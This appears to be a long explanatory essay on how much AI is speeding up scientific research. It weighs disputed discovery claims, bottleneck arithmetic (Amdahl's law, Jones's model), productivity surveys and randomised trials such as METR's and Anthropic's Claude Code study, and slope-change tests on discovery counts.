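In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then at OpenAI, announced on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. He deleted the post after Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs a website that catalogues the problems, called it a serious misrepresentation. GPT-5 had found published papers that already contained the solutions. Bloom's site listed the problems as open only because he didn't know of those papers.

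The solutions were correct, but mathematicians had already published them and deserved the credit. The AI's contribution was to find them. Mark Sellke, one of the researchers who ran the search, had said openly that it took thousands of queries. Finding a forgotten proof is useful because it saves others from working on a solved problem, but it should count as faster literature search. Within about three months, AI was helping to produce new solutions to Erdős problems, so Weil's mistake was not proof that AI couldn't do this.

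A dispute from September 2026 is harder to settle. Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reported an objection from Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen. He said it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic had told The New York Times that it did not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not see them (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026).

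If Mestre is right that the two findings match, the second finding is some evidence that the system is real, but it also makes the discovery less new. The Copenhagen team would presumably have published eventually, so the AI's contribution to progress would be, at most, producing the finding months or years sooner. Nobody can yet judge the system's importance, because its function was still unknown as of early October.

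Whether the discovery is due to the AI depends on what people told the agents to look for. Anthropic has responded to the question of whether the Copenhagen data leaked into Claude or reached its biologists, but not to Mestre's suggestion about human guidance. A full record of the instructions and the choices people made along the way would help settle that. The 950 agents worked for 21 hours, which is about 20,000 agent-hours for one announced finding. To estimate how often such searches succeed, outsiders would also need to know how many other searches Anthropic ran and how many of their leads failed in the laboratory.

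## How much faster research can go when only some of its tasks speed up

Even an AI system that makes real discoveries does only part of the work of research. People, instruments and living cells do the rest at the same pace as before. Simple arithmetic shows how much this unchanged part limits the overall speedup, and therefore how much of the work AI would have to take over for a compression claim to come true.

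### The basic formula

Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI can take over 38 days of the work. If AI does its part ten times as fast as people did, that part takes 3.8 days. The other 62 days don't change, so the project takes 65.8 days and goes 1.5 times as fast. If AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 62 days, so it would go only 1.6 times as fast.

In general, if AI takes over a share p of the work and does it s times as fast, the speed-up of the whole is:

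1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here 1 − p is the time the rest of the work takes and p/s is the time AI takes, both as fractions of the original total. This is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to calculate how much one faster component speeds up a machine. However large s becomes, the overall speed-up can't exceed 1/(1 − p).

| Share of the work AI takes over | AI twice as fast | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | AI instant |
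|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38% | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 2.0 | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

A tenfold speed-up, such as Amodei expects in biology, requires AI to take over at least 90% of the work, and at exactly 90% it would have to do that work instantly. If AI were 20 times as fast as people, it would need to do about 95% of the work. Faster AI also helps more when it does more of the work. Making AI 100 times as fast as people instead of 10 makes the project about 5% faster when AI does 38% of the work, and more than five times as fast when it does 99%.

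The share should count only work that people no longer have to do. If the scientists in the example needed ten days to check what AI had done, the project would take at least 72 days and the speed-up would be at most 1.4.

### Saving labour and saving time

The formula works for hours of labour and for calendar time, but p can be very different for each. Suppose a study of ageing in mice takes four months of design and analysis and six months of waiting for the mice to grow old. If AI halves the labour, the scientists get twice as much done per hour, but the study takes eight months instead of ten, so it is only 1.25 times as fast.

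While the mice age, the scientists can work on something else. With enough cages, they could use the hours they save to run twice as many studies per year. This helps when the studies are independent. But suppose a discovery needs five studies in a row, each designed around the results of the one before. The series used to take 50 months and now takes 40. Even if AI did all the design and analysis instantly, the series would still take 30 months because the mice have to age, and running other series alongside it would not shorten it.

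Saving labour doesn't always shorten a project. If a programmer used to spend two months writing analysis software while waiting for mice to age, and AI now writes it in an hour, the project saves two months of labour but no calendar time. In *AI in Science*, a Google study by Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), scientists report that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week. To work out how much sooner their projects finish, we would also need to know which tasks had been holding the projects up.

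### Jones's model, and what happens when tasks can replace one another

The basic formula assumes that every discovery needs a fixed amount of each task. Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, uses a more flexible model in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). In his model, the speed-up depends on the share of tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

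Economists describe the strength of bottlenecks with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one thing can make up for less of another. Extra wheels cannot make up for a missing engine, so the elasticity between wheels and engines is zero. Two brands of petrol can replace each other almost perfectly, so their elasticity is very high. Research tasks usually fall in between. A chemist who can simulate a thousand molecules may need to make fewer of them in the laboratory, but still has to make some.

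In Jones's model, the elasticity determines how the outputs of different tasks average together. If two equally important tasks each have an output of 1 and one then becomes infinitely productive, the overall output stays at 1 when the elasticity is zero, because the slower task limits it. It rises only to 2 when the elasticity is one half, and grows without limit when the elasticity is 1 or more.

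Jones also lets a laboratory with a fixed budget move money towards the tasks that hold it back. If p is now the share of spending on the tasks that AI takes over, and AI does them at no cost, his equations give a maximum speed-up of

(1/(1 − p))^(1/(1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity and is less than 1. This is the limit from the basic formula raised to a power, and the power grows as tasks become easier to substitute.

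| Elasticity of substitution | Largest speed-up if AI does 38% of the work | Share AI must do for a tenfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the basic formula) | 1.6 | 90% |
| 1/3 | 2.0 | 78% |
| 1/2 | 2.6 | 68% |
| 2/3 | 4.2 | 54% |
| 1 | No limit | Any share, if AI is productive enough |

Jones focuses on an elasticity of one half. In the United States and other rich countries, about a third of research spending goes on machines, buildings and materials, and the rest on people. If everything in that third became infinitely productive, research would go 2.25 times as fast. The basic formula gives 1.5, because the laboratory can use the money it saves to buy 50% more human work. In Jones's version, the abundant machine work also substitutes for some human work, which multiplies the speed by 1.5 again. But AI cannot replace a telescope or a building. If it does only half of the non-human work,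 infinite intelligence would speed up research by only 44%.

For larger gains, AI has to take over tasks that people do now. If AI were infinitely good at everything machines do, taking over a quarter of these tasks could make research up to 4 times as fast, and taking over 90% could make it up to 225 times as fast. A tenfold speed-up would require taking over slightly more than half. Applying this to Amodei's prediction, Jones concludes that even millions of copies of a brilliant AI would not speed up progress tenfold if more than half of human research tasks cannot happen inside a computer.

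The figure of 225 is much less plausible than it looks, because the laboratory would have to spend its whole budget on the few tasks that AI couldn't do, and do 15 times as much of them as before. It might be able to hire more technicians. But if the remaining task is a clinical trial, it would need far more patients, and more money wouldn't make a slow disease progress faster. For steps like these, applying the basic formula to calendar time gives a better estimate.

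The best evidence for an elasticity of about one half comes from earlier work by Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor, who estimated it for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. It was below 1 in every field, and the median was about one half. However, they studied how results varied with the people on a team, so the estimate may not apply to machines. There is also some historical support for the estimate. Jones points out that a computer can do in a minute a regression that would take him a lifetime by hand, but economics has not sped up nearly as much.

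New research methods can also change the share of work that AI cannot do. In the 100-day project, 62 days remained after AI had done its part. If a new method made a 30-day experiment unnecessary, only 32 days would be left and the project would go 3.1 times as fast. AlphaFold did something like this for biologists who can now look up a protein's shape. But new tools can also create human work. In her comments on Jones's paper, the economist Bronwyn Hall describes how computing transformed important tasks in particle physics while people kept doing a large share of the research.

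Jones argues that bottlenecks also arise between fields, which matters for claims about the whole economy or human health. Someone saved from cancer can still die of heart disease or develop dementia, so very fast progress in one field only partly makes up for slow progress in another. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for a century's worth of progress in which medicine stands still. By Jones's reasoning, such uneven progress would improve people's lives by much less than a century's worth.

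### What Anthropic measured and what it modelled

To use the model, someone has to list the tasks in each field and find out which of them AI can do. Jones was a lead author of Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), which attempts this. Jones and colleagues used SciNet, a catalogue that divides science into 34 fields and 7,262 tasks. They had a language model assign each of 207,049 research sessions with Claude to a task, and they surveyed 528 researchers.

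*Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (Park, 2026) reports that the sessions took place in August and September 2026 on individual subscriptions, so the sample leaves out use through company accounts. On 5,000 artificial transcripts with known answers, the classifier chose the right field 83% of the time and the right task 69%. When the researchers kept only the sessions classified with the most confidence, the broad results hardly changed.

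Data analysis took up 33.7% of scientists' ordinary Claude sessions and 48.1% of those in Claude Code, the programming tool, compared with an estimated 27.6% of their research time, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). Gathering data takes about as much research time as analysing it, but made up only about 12% of sessions. Scientists in the survey ranked data gathering and coming up with ideas as the most important activities, but used Claude relatively little for either. They hardly used it for most physical tasks.

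The study's acceleration figures come from a model. The Chinese outlet 新智元 reports in *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告：全球科研产出或拉爆16倍* (2026) that AI could take over 27 to 52% of the researcher hours in a new study, with a median of 38%, if scientists made full use of what it can already do. Output would then be 2.02 times as high in statistics and 1.96 times as high in computer science. The article describes the doubling as something Claude has already done. Park makes clear that the authors present the doubling as a scenario that rests on assumptions, not a forecast.

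The numbers are roughly what the basic formula gives. A share of 52% limits the speedup to 2.1 times, and the median share of 38% limits it to 1.6 times, so a typical field would gain less than statistics. The study's largest figure, a 15- or 16-fold rise in output in statistics and computer science, assumes that AI takes over every step that isn't physical. On the basic formula, a rise that large would mean physical work makes up only about 6% of research in those two fields. Physical work is a much larger part of chemistry or medicine, so 新智元's headline is wrong to apply the 16-fold figure to science as a whole.

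Even the 38% figure relies on language models, which helped to build the catalogue of tasks and estimate how long each one takes. A language model also judged how well AI could do each task. The scenarios are useful for showing which fields have the most to gain, but finding out whether statisticians really produce twice as much would require measuring their output.

### Eight times as much code

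Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors each added eight times as much finished code per day to the shared program as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, worked out how much more research this implies. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time on code, that AI had not helped with the other half, and that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one.

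With an elasticity of 1, research output is the square root of code multiplied by the square root of everything else. Eight times as much code with the same amount of everything else gives √8, or about 2.8, times as much research. This is the uplift for each researcher, the change in output from having AI.

The uplift depends surprisingly little on the elasticity. It is still 2.7 at an elasticity of one half, the figure for Jones's median field. But to produce eight times as much code at that elasticity, researchers would have to write it 23 times as fast and spend only 17% of their time on it. Kwa doubts that the change was so extreme and concludes that the elasticity is probably higher. At an elasticity of zero, an eightfold rise in useful code is impossible. If code had been half the work and now took no time, researchers could do twice as much of everything else and would need only twice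 as much code. So if bottlenecks are very strong, about three quarters of the new code must be surplus.

AI research also needs computing power for experiments, which AI does not increase by writing code. Kwa used a rule of thumb from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which overall progress rises with researcher output to the power of 0.55. By this rule, multiplying researcher output by 2.8 makes progress 1.8 times as fast. For the first quarter of 2026, when code output was 5.8 times the old level, the same method gives progress 1.6 times as fast. Anthropic said in April that AI had fallen well short of doubling the company's pace of progress.

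Kwa's colleagues at METR do not all accept his estimate, and he lists several weaknesses himself:

- AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In an earlier METR trial, developers who could use AI wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for each task. Dividing the eightfold rise by 1.83, Kwa's rough central figure, lowers the uplift to 2.1.
- Much of the new code may be barely useful, because people now write things that were not worth the effort before.
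- AI may help most with routine code and least with the code that matters.
- People may spend more time on code than is good for their research, because writing it with AI is fun or because managers can count it.

Nate Rush, one of the colleagues who disagree, thinks wordier code and low-value code could reduce the real increase to about 2.5-fold. The uplift would then be 1.6, and overall progress would be 1.3 times as fast. But Kwa leaves out any help with reading, planning and writing. If AI had also doubled what researchers get done outside coding, the uplift would be 4. Kwa's own best guess for the uplift is about 2.5. METR has since examined Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

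An eightfold rise in an intermediate output is therefore consistent with anything from a modest speed-up of AI research to a doubling or more of its pace, though all of these estimates are well below eightfold.

### Ideas are getting harder to find

So far the arithmetic has assumed that the next discovery takes as much work as the last. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors tested this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by comparing the growth of various technologies with the number of researchers working on them. Chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but doing so took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Bloom and his co-authors estimated that research effort across the American economy has to double every 13 years to keep growth at the same rate.

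If that continued and the number of researchers stopped growing, a one-time 1.6-fold speed-up would make up for about nine years of rising difficulty. This is the largest speed-up that 38% automation can give under the basic formula. After those nine years, progress would be slower than when AI arrived, though still faster than without AI.

A compression claim faces a bigger problem if discoveries get harder because people have already made the easy ones. Fifty years of progress in five would then bring fifty years' worth of added difficulty. At the rate Bloom and his co-authors found, by the end of the five years each step would take about 14 times as much effort as at the start, so keeping up a tenfold pace would take about 144 times the original effort. Jones makes the same point with a term for how past progress affects new progress. He expects a surge in AI capability to affect growth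 more at first than in the long run.

Bloom and his co-authors set a demanding standard because they asked how much research effort it takes to sustain a constant percentage rate of growth. Doubling the transistors on a chip added a few thousand in the early 1970s but adds billions today. Difficulty also varies by field, and a new tool can open up a supply of easy problems. Doubling research effort every 13 years is also a small increase compared with the growth MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, in which AI research effort multiplies by 25 every year. If they are right, and the extra effort can go where it is needed, the growing difficulty of finding ideas would slow progress without stopping the acceleration.

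### How optimists answer

Optimists can accept the basic formula and still expect a large speed-up, because the share of work that AI can do is rising. The limit on the speed-up rises faster as that share approaches 100%. Going from 38% to 50% raises the limit from 1.6 to 2, but going from 90% to 95% raises it from 10 to 20, and each further halving of the remaining work doubles it. A small effect in 2026 is therefore weak evidence against a large one in 2030. Jones agrees that AI could multiply progress enormously in pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all the work is thinking. He expects much less in drug development and particle physics, where experiments are a large part of the work.

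SciNet estimates that teaching, reviewing and other non-research tasks take up 63.4% of researchers' time. If AI took over all of these tasks, researchers could spend 2.7 times as many hours on research, even if AI didn't speed up any research task. This would help most in fields where researchers' time is scarce, and least in those where researchers are waiting for equipment or patients. Universities would also have to let AI do the teaching.

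A better reply is that intelligence can reduce the number of times a project has to repeat its slow steps. About one in ten drug candidates that enter human trials succeeds, so each new drug takes about ten attempts. If AI chose candidates well enough for one in five to succeed, the same number of trials would produce twice as many drugs, even if each trial took as long as before. This fits Amodei's argument that a shortage of talent limits how often major discoveries come. Someone who counts only the tasks that AI does faster will miss this gain.

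*The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) offers some evidence on whether this has begun. It reports that nearly half of the 637 researchers in the Google survey had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. If AI had mainly helped them discard bad ideas before testing, the backlog would probably have shrunk. For now, AI seems to supply ideas faster than laboratories can test them, although some of these ideas may be better than earlier ones. The share that succeed when tested will show whether they are.

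Smaller gains would matter too. Jones calculates that if AI raised the economy's productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, living standards after 150 years would be about 50 times today's, compared with about 15 times at the old rate. Productivity growth would be less than 1.5 times as fast, which requires far less automation than a tenfold speed-up. Most people would still regard the result as a transformation, even though it would take generations to arrive.

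## What trials and surveys of people using AI have found

A calculation of how much AI speeds up research can only be as accurate as its figure for uplift. Researchers estimate uplift in four main ways, which the table lists from weakest to strongest.

| Design | What it compares | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Work done with AI and the user's guess at the same work without it | People guess badly, and keen users are likelier to answer |
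| Users and non-users | People who chose AI and people who did not | The two groups already differed |
| Before and after | The same people's output at two dates | Other things changed between the dates |
| Randomised trial | People or tasks that chance has sorted into AI and no AI | People refuse or ignore the sorting, and the trial may be short or narrow |

### What scientists report

OpenAI gives some academic scientists free access to ChatGPT. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) used software to sort more than half a million research messages from 1,819 of these scientists. They found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's messages. Such logs are a good record of what people use ChatGPT for, but they can't show how the work would have gone without it, so the team also surveyed scientists about that, and 251 responded.

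Scientists in one study estimated that they were about 1.9 times as efficient with AI as without it, for work of the same quality, according to 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), a Chinese account of the study. 许's *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (2026), another account, adds that they thought coding would take nearly three times as long without AI, and coming up with ideas twice as long.

Scientists in Google's survey reported saving nearly seven hours a week, and Codreanu and colleagues found that most of this time goes back into research. Saving seven hours in a 40-hour week makes a scientist about 1.2 times as fast overall. That would be consistent with the figure of 1.9 if AI helped with tasks that used to take 15 hours a week and now take 8.

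Checking AI's output takes up some of the time it saves. Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, quotes Codreanu as saying that 46% of those who save time spend more than a quarter of that time checking the output. In OpenAI's survey, about 45% said that the time they spent checking or correcting answers limited AI's value.

Both surveys probably reached people who like AI more than most scientists do. OpenAI's respondents had signed up for its free plan, and Google recruited respondents through online panels, where frequent AI users may be overrepresented. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville, whom 许 quotes, doubts the reported gains because people, especially AI enthusiasts, judge their own productivity badly.

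Surveys are more trustworthy on questions that scientists can answer from experience. A biologist knows whether she is now waiting for the laboratory, even though she can't observe how long last month's analysis would have taken without AI. In Google's survey, 44% said that over the past two years their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage, such as physical experiments or data collection, which a count of papers or code would not show. Many of them also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, which fits this shift.

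OpenAI's survey found that 98% of respondents expect AI to speed up discovery in their field, which is a forecast. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) reports that the survey asked scientists to imagine an important discovery that would take ten years without AI. About half expected AI to bring it forward by three to six years, a compression factor of 1.4 to 2.5. A factor of 10 would bring it forward by nine years.

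### Felt speed and measured speed

The best-known evidence that people misjudge their own speed comes from a trial METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks they meant to do on their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers thought afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

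A task that would have taken the developers 100 minutes without AI took them about 119 minutes with it, and they believed it had taken about 80. They overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Correcting for an error that large would reduce the 1.9 in OpenAI's survey to about 1.3, although nobody knows whether scientists in late 2026 misjudge their speed by as much.

The slowdown result is now out of date, because the developers used AI tools from February to June 2025. Even for those tools, the 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer task times, so the true effect could have been close to zero. But there is still reason to distrust self-reports, because people who do a task with AI never see how long it would have taken them without it.

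### People who choose AI are different

Comparing the output of AI users and non-users avoids guesswork about speed. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March 2026. About 20% regularly used coding agents, which are AI tools that write and run code on their own. Over the previous six months, these users had posted about 75% more working papers (papers made public before journal review) than others in the same discipline and career stage.

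Crediting AI with the whole 75% would be a mistake. Researchers at top universities were 40% more likely than others to use the agents, and doctoral students were more than twice as likely as tenured professors. The survey could adjust for career stage but not for ambition, energy or a good supply of data. Users also submitted no more papers to journals than other researchers. The survey warns against treating the differences between users and non-users as effects of AI.

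*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) draws on records of software developers' output from before they used AI. The early adopters were already nearly two standard deviations more productive than their colleagues. If the study had only compared users with non-users after adoption, it would have wrongly attributed this existing lead to AI.

### More code, and a little more software

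A before-and-after comparison measures each person's output against their own earlier output, so lasting differences between people don't affect the result. In one such comparison, He and colleagues followed 802 developers at a company that pays for AI tools without limit. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it goes in. By April 2026 the average developer was making 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 figure of 21.2.

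Part of that rise occurred among all developers in the same months, whether or not they used the AI tools. After subtracting this shared part, He and colleagues found that each developer's own use of AI was associated with a gain of about 1.5 times. The shared part could also be due to AI, since the company had introduced AI reviewers for everyone's code, or to pressure to meet the target. He and colleagues therefore place AI's effect between about 1.5 and 2.09 times. Even the lower figure is uncertain, because two stricter methods put the average gain after adoption at only 14 to 18% and could not rule out zero gain.

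The extra pull requests were real changes, on average larger than before, and many added features. But someone had to review them, and the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold while the total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold. The company dealt with this mostly by letting AI do the reviewing. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and many of the remaining human reviews were approvals without a comment. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes than before, so there was no sudden drop in quality. A count of pull requests doesn't measure what the new code did for the company's customers.

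Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured later stages of the work, closer to the customer, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. People often try a new tool when they are starting a busy project, so their output would have risen anyway. To allow for this, they matched each adopter with a developer from the same week a year earlier who had been similarly active up to that point. The table gives their estimates for developers who had adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside them and agents that work alone.

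| Output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

AI appears to have made these developers 17 times as productive when measured by lines of code, but 1.3 times as productive when measured by releases, the versions that users can install. This gap is a reason for caution about the eightfold rise in code at Anthropic. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and the human work that follows, half the figure Jones uses for research. Bottlenecks in software therefore look even stronger than the ones he assumes.

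Demirer and colleagues also examined four large marketplaces for apps and other software. They found more new apps since mid-2025, with a sharp rise on Apple's App Store and little change on SourceForge, but the total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. MIT Sloan, where Demirer works, describes the same gap in downloads and user reviews. A larger share of new apps now fail to find even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them, and the data can't separate these explanations. The marketplaces also don't include software that companies write for their own use, where AI could be helping more.

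Developers in both studies chose when to adopt AI, so matching and adjustment cannot rule out hidden differences between adopters and others. Demirer and colleagues checked their figures for autocomplete against earlier field experiments and found no sign that adopters' output was already growing faster than others' before they adopted. Hidden differences might inflate all the figures in the table, but they would not easily explain why the gain shrinks from 17.3 to 1.3 for the same people.

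### Why METR could not repeat its trial

Random assignment removes the bias that comes from who chooses to use AI, as long as people accept the assignment. In August 2025 METR began a second trial with 10 developers from its first trial and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. For the returning developers, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, objected to posts that presented the 18% as a new finding of higher productivity, and METR doesn't treat it as one either.

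METR (2026) explained in February that the data had become unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks in case those tasks were randomly assigned to be done without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

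Suppose a developer has seven tasks that take five hours each with or without AI, and three that take 20 hours each by hand but two with AI. If she submits only the first seven, the trial will show no speed-up, even though AI cuts her work across all ten from 95 hours to 41, making her 2.3 times as fast. METR thinks only a minority of developers and tasks were missing from its trial, so the real bias is probably smaller than in this example. It thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the speed-up. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have made developers more selective.

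Task times had become hard to measure because some developers ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, and could not say how many hours a task had taken. Trials that time single tasks suited the tools of early 2025, when developers mostly did one thing at a time.

### Anthropic's trial with social scientists

A trial can avoid some of these problems by assigning people instead of tasks and counting everything they produce. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (7 December 2026) reported the results of such a trial. Thomas Lyttelton, Maxim Massenkoff and Nathan Wilmers recruited 1,208 quantitative social scientists in the United States and Canada from March onwards. Of these, 248 already used coding agents and were followed separately. The researchers randomised the other 960, offering 400 of them two months of free access to Claude Code,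 with a tutorial, and using the remaining 560 as the control group.

*클로드 코드 받은 연구자, 프로젝트는 14% 늘었지만 논문 성과는 뚜렷한 차이 없었다* (송, 2026) gives the fullest account of the design. The researchers assigned whole departments to either the group with access or the control group, which made it less likely that people in the control group would learn the tool from colleagues. They registered in advance what they would measure and how they would analyse it. After six months, 82% of the group with access and 79% of the control group answered the survey, so uneven dropout is unlikely to explain the results.

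| Outcome after six months | Offered Claude Code, compared with the control group | Early adopters, compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical projects started | 14% more | 24% more |
| Papers posted or submitted | 3.5% more (from 6.4% fewer to 14.5% more) | 27% more |
| Quality of papers | 0.02 standard deviations higher | 0.28 higher |

The middle column is the evidence about AI's effect. Offering people Claude Code led them to start more projects, but any effect on papers was too small for the trial to detect. Claude Opus 5.5 graded the papers. The 0.02 is a fiftieth of the typical spread between papers and is indistinguishable from zero.

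The last column shows what a comparison of users with non-users would have suggested. The early adopters produced more and better papers, which the authors take as a sign that productive researchers adopt new tools sooner. Part of the lead could still be due to AI, since the early adopters had used the agents for longer and in more parts of their work. He and colleagues also found that developers' gains grew as they used AI more. But level of use was not randomly assigned in either group, so the trial can't show how much of the 27% is due to AI.

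The projects figure is less reliable than the papers figure because participants reported their own projects, which are harder to verify than posted papers. Someone with a free coding agent may count an idea as a started project once the agent has run a quick analysis. Massenkoff works for Anthropic, and Wilmers took a paid position there during the study, though MIT Sloan funded the work and Anthropic supplied only accounts and computing. Bias in Anthropic's favour is not the main worry, since a company that sells coding agents would presumably have preferred a finding of more papers.

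The trial measured the effect of offering people the tool, which is smaller than the effect of using it. At six months, 46% of the group with access regularly used coding agents, as did 27% of the control group, who had found the tools themselves. 雷峰网's *Anthropic 最新研究：AI 救不起科研？* reports a calculation that accounts for this. The offer raised average use by about 0.9 hours a day, and about three extra hours of use a day over the six months was associated with starting one more project.

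Participants' answers about their daily work suggest why access to AI did not lead to more papers. People with access used AI more than those without for cleaning data (34% against 25%), analysis (42% against 35%) and checking whether results hold up under other assumptions (39% against 28%), but hardly more for finding ideas or designing studies. Yet among researchers who did not use coding agents, 56% named getting data as a moderate or major constraint and 49% named writing, compared with 34% for cleaning data and coding. More than half of the group with access said coding had become faster or easier, but only 6% said they had more time to think or write. This fits the bottleneck formula. Few participants came close to the full use of AI that Anthropic assumed in its November scenarios.

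In contrast to the other results, among people who had spent more time coding than writing before the trial, those with access to Claude Code produced 23.6% more papers than those without it. This would be expected if AI helps most where coding is the bottleneck. But the researchers had not planned this comparison, and looking at enough subgroups will turn up a large difference in one of them by chance. A new trial that recruited only heavy coders would be a good test.

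### Whether six months is long enough

A social scientist who started a project in March would rarely have a paper ready by September. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Gave 400 Scientists Claude Code*, points out that the additional projects could still become papers. Even within the six months, papers may have risen by 14%, as much as projects did, because that figure lies just inside the confidence interval, so "no more papers" is too strong a summary.

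Six months is long enough to test another way Claude Code could lead to more papers, which is by helping researchers finish work they have already started. Many participants must have had data in hand and analysis half done in March. The measure of papers also included revisions resubmitted to journals, which often need the kind of extra checks Claude Code is good at. If coding had been holding these papers up, more of them should have come out by September. The trial could have missed an increase of a few per cent, but it would have detected a doubling of output within six months among participants offered access.

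If the new projects only need more time, papers will rise by roughly 14% after a year or two. If writing and data collection limit how many projects researchers can finish, the unfinished ones will accumulate, much like the untested hypotheses in Google's survey. The number of projects that researchers have open at once, and the share they abandon, would help to distinguish these outcomes before the papers appear.

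A longer follow-up of the same people has a problem similar to METR's, because the control group is starting to use the tools too. After the two months of free access ended, 31% of the group that had received it paid for Claude Max, the subscription that includes Claude Code, compared with 14% of the control group. Among respondents who had received nothing from the trial, regular use of coding agents rose from 20% in March to 40% by early October. If that continues, most of the control group will be using the same tools by 2028, and the trial will be comparing people who started in the spring of 2026 with people who started a little later.

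## Looking for a change in the rate of discovery

A trial needs people who work without AI, and they are getting hard to find. A count of discoveries over many years doesn't need a control group, because each field can be compared with its own past. If AI is speeding up a field, the count should show a slope change, which is a lasting change in how fast a measured series rises or falls, rather than a single jump.

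### How to test for a slope change

The series should date from before AI could have affected it. Anyone who draws up a list of important problems in 2026 may favour the ones AI has just solved, without meaning to. The tester then names a break date, from which AI might have had an effect, and fits a line that can bend there:

y = a + bt before the break date

y = a + bt + d + c(t − t₀) after it

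Here t is time, t₀ is the break date, b is the baseline slope, d is a one-time jump and c is the slope change. If the series grows by a percentage, y is the logarithm of the measurement. One measurement after the break is not enough to separate c from d, because a jump alone fits it exactly as well as a slope change alone.

A change in slope needs stronger evidence if the tester chose its date after looking at the data. A line that can bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, so a better fit alone doesn't show that the rate changed. In one of its tests of whether AI capabilities had accelerated, Epoch AI chose between a straight line and a line with a single break using the Bayesian information criterion, which adds a penalty for every extra quantity a model estimates. With 24 monthly figures, a line with a slope change at a date fixed beforehand must cut the squared error by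 about 12% to beat the straight line on this criterion, or by about 23% if the date is also estimated from the data.

When discoveries are rare, we need to calculate how likely the observed number would be at the old rate. At just under two a year, mathematicians would have solved about 1.2 of the problems on Green's list in the first eight months of 2026. They and their AI systems solved two, plus half of another. If the rate had not changed, the chance of solving two or more would be about one in three, so this is very weak evidence of a speed-up.

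Even a clear change in slope doesn't show what caused it. People may have put more effort into the search, reported more of what they found, or started counting less important discoveries.

### Software flaws, open problems and speed records

In August 2026 METR gathered all the series of discoveries it could find and looked for changes in slope, with January 2026 as the suggested break date. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain. METR judged most of the slopes by eye.

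The sharpest rise was in software vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could exploit. The last column of the table scales the 2026 count up to a full year.

| Source of the count | 2025 | 2026 so far | Yearly pace compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL, a tool for transferring data | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times |
| OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times |
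| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times |
| US National Vulnerability Database | Full-year total | The same total by early August | About 1.7 times |

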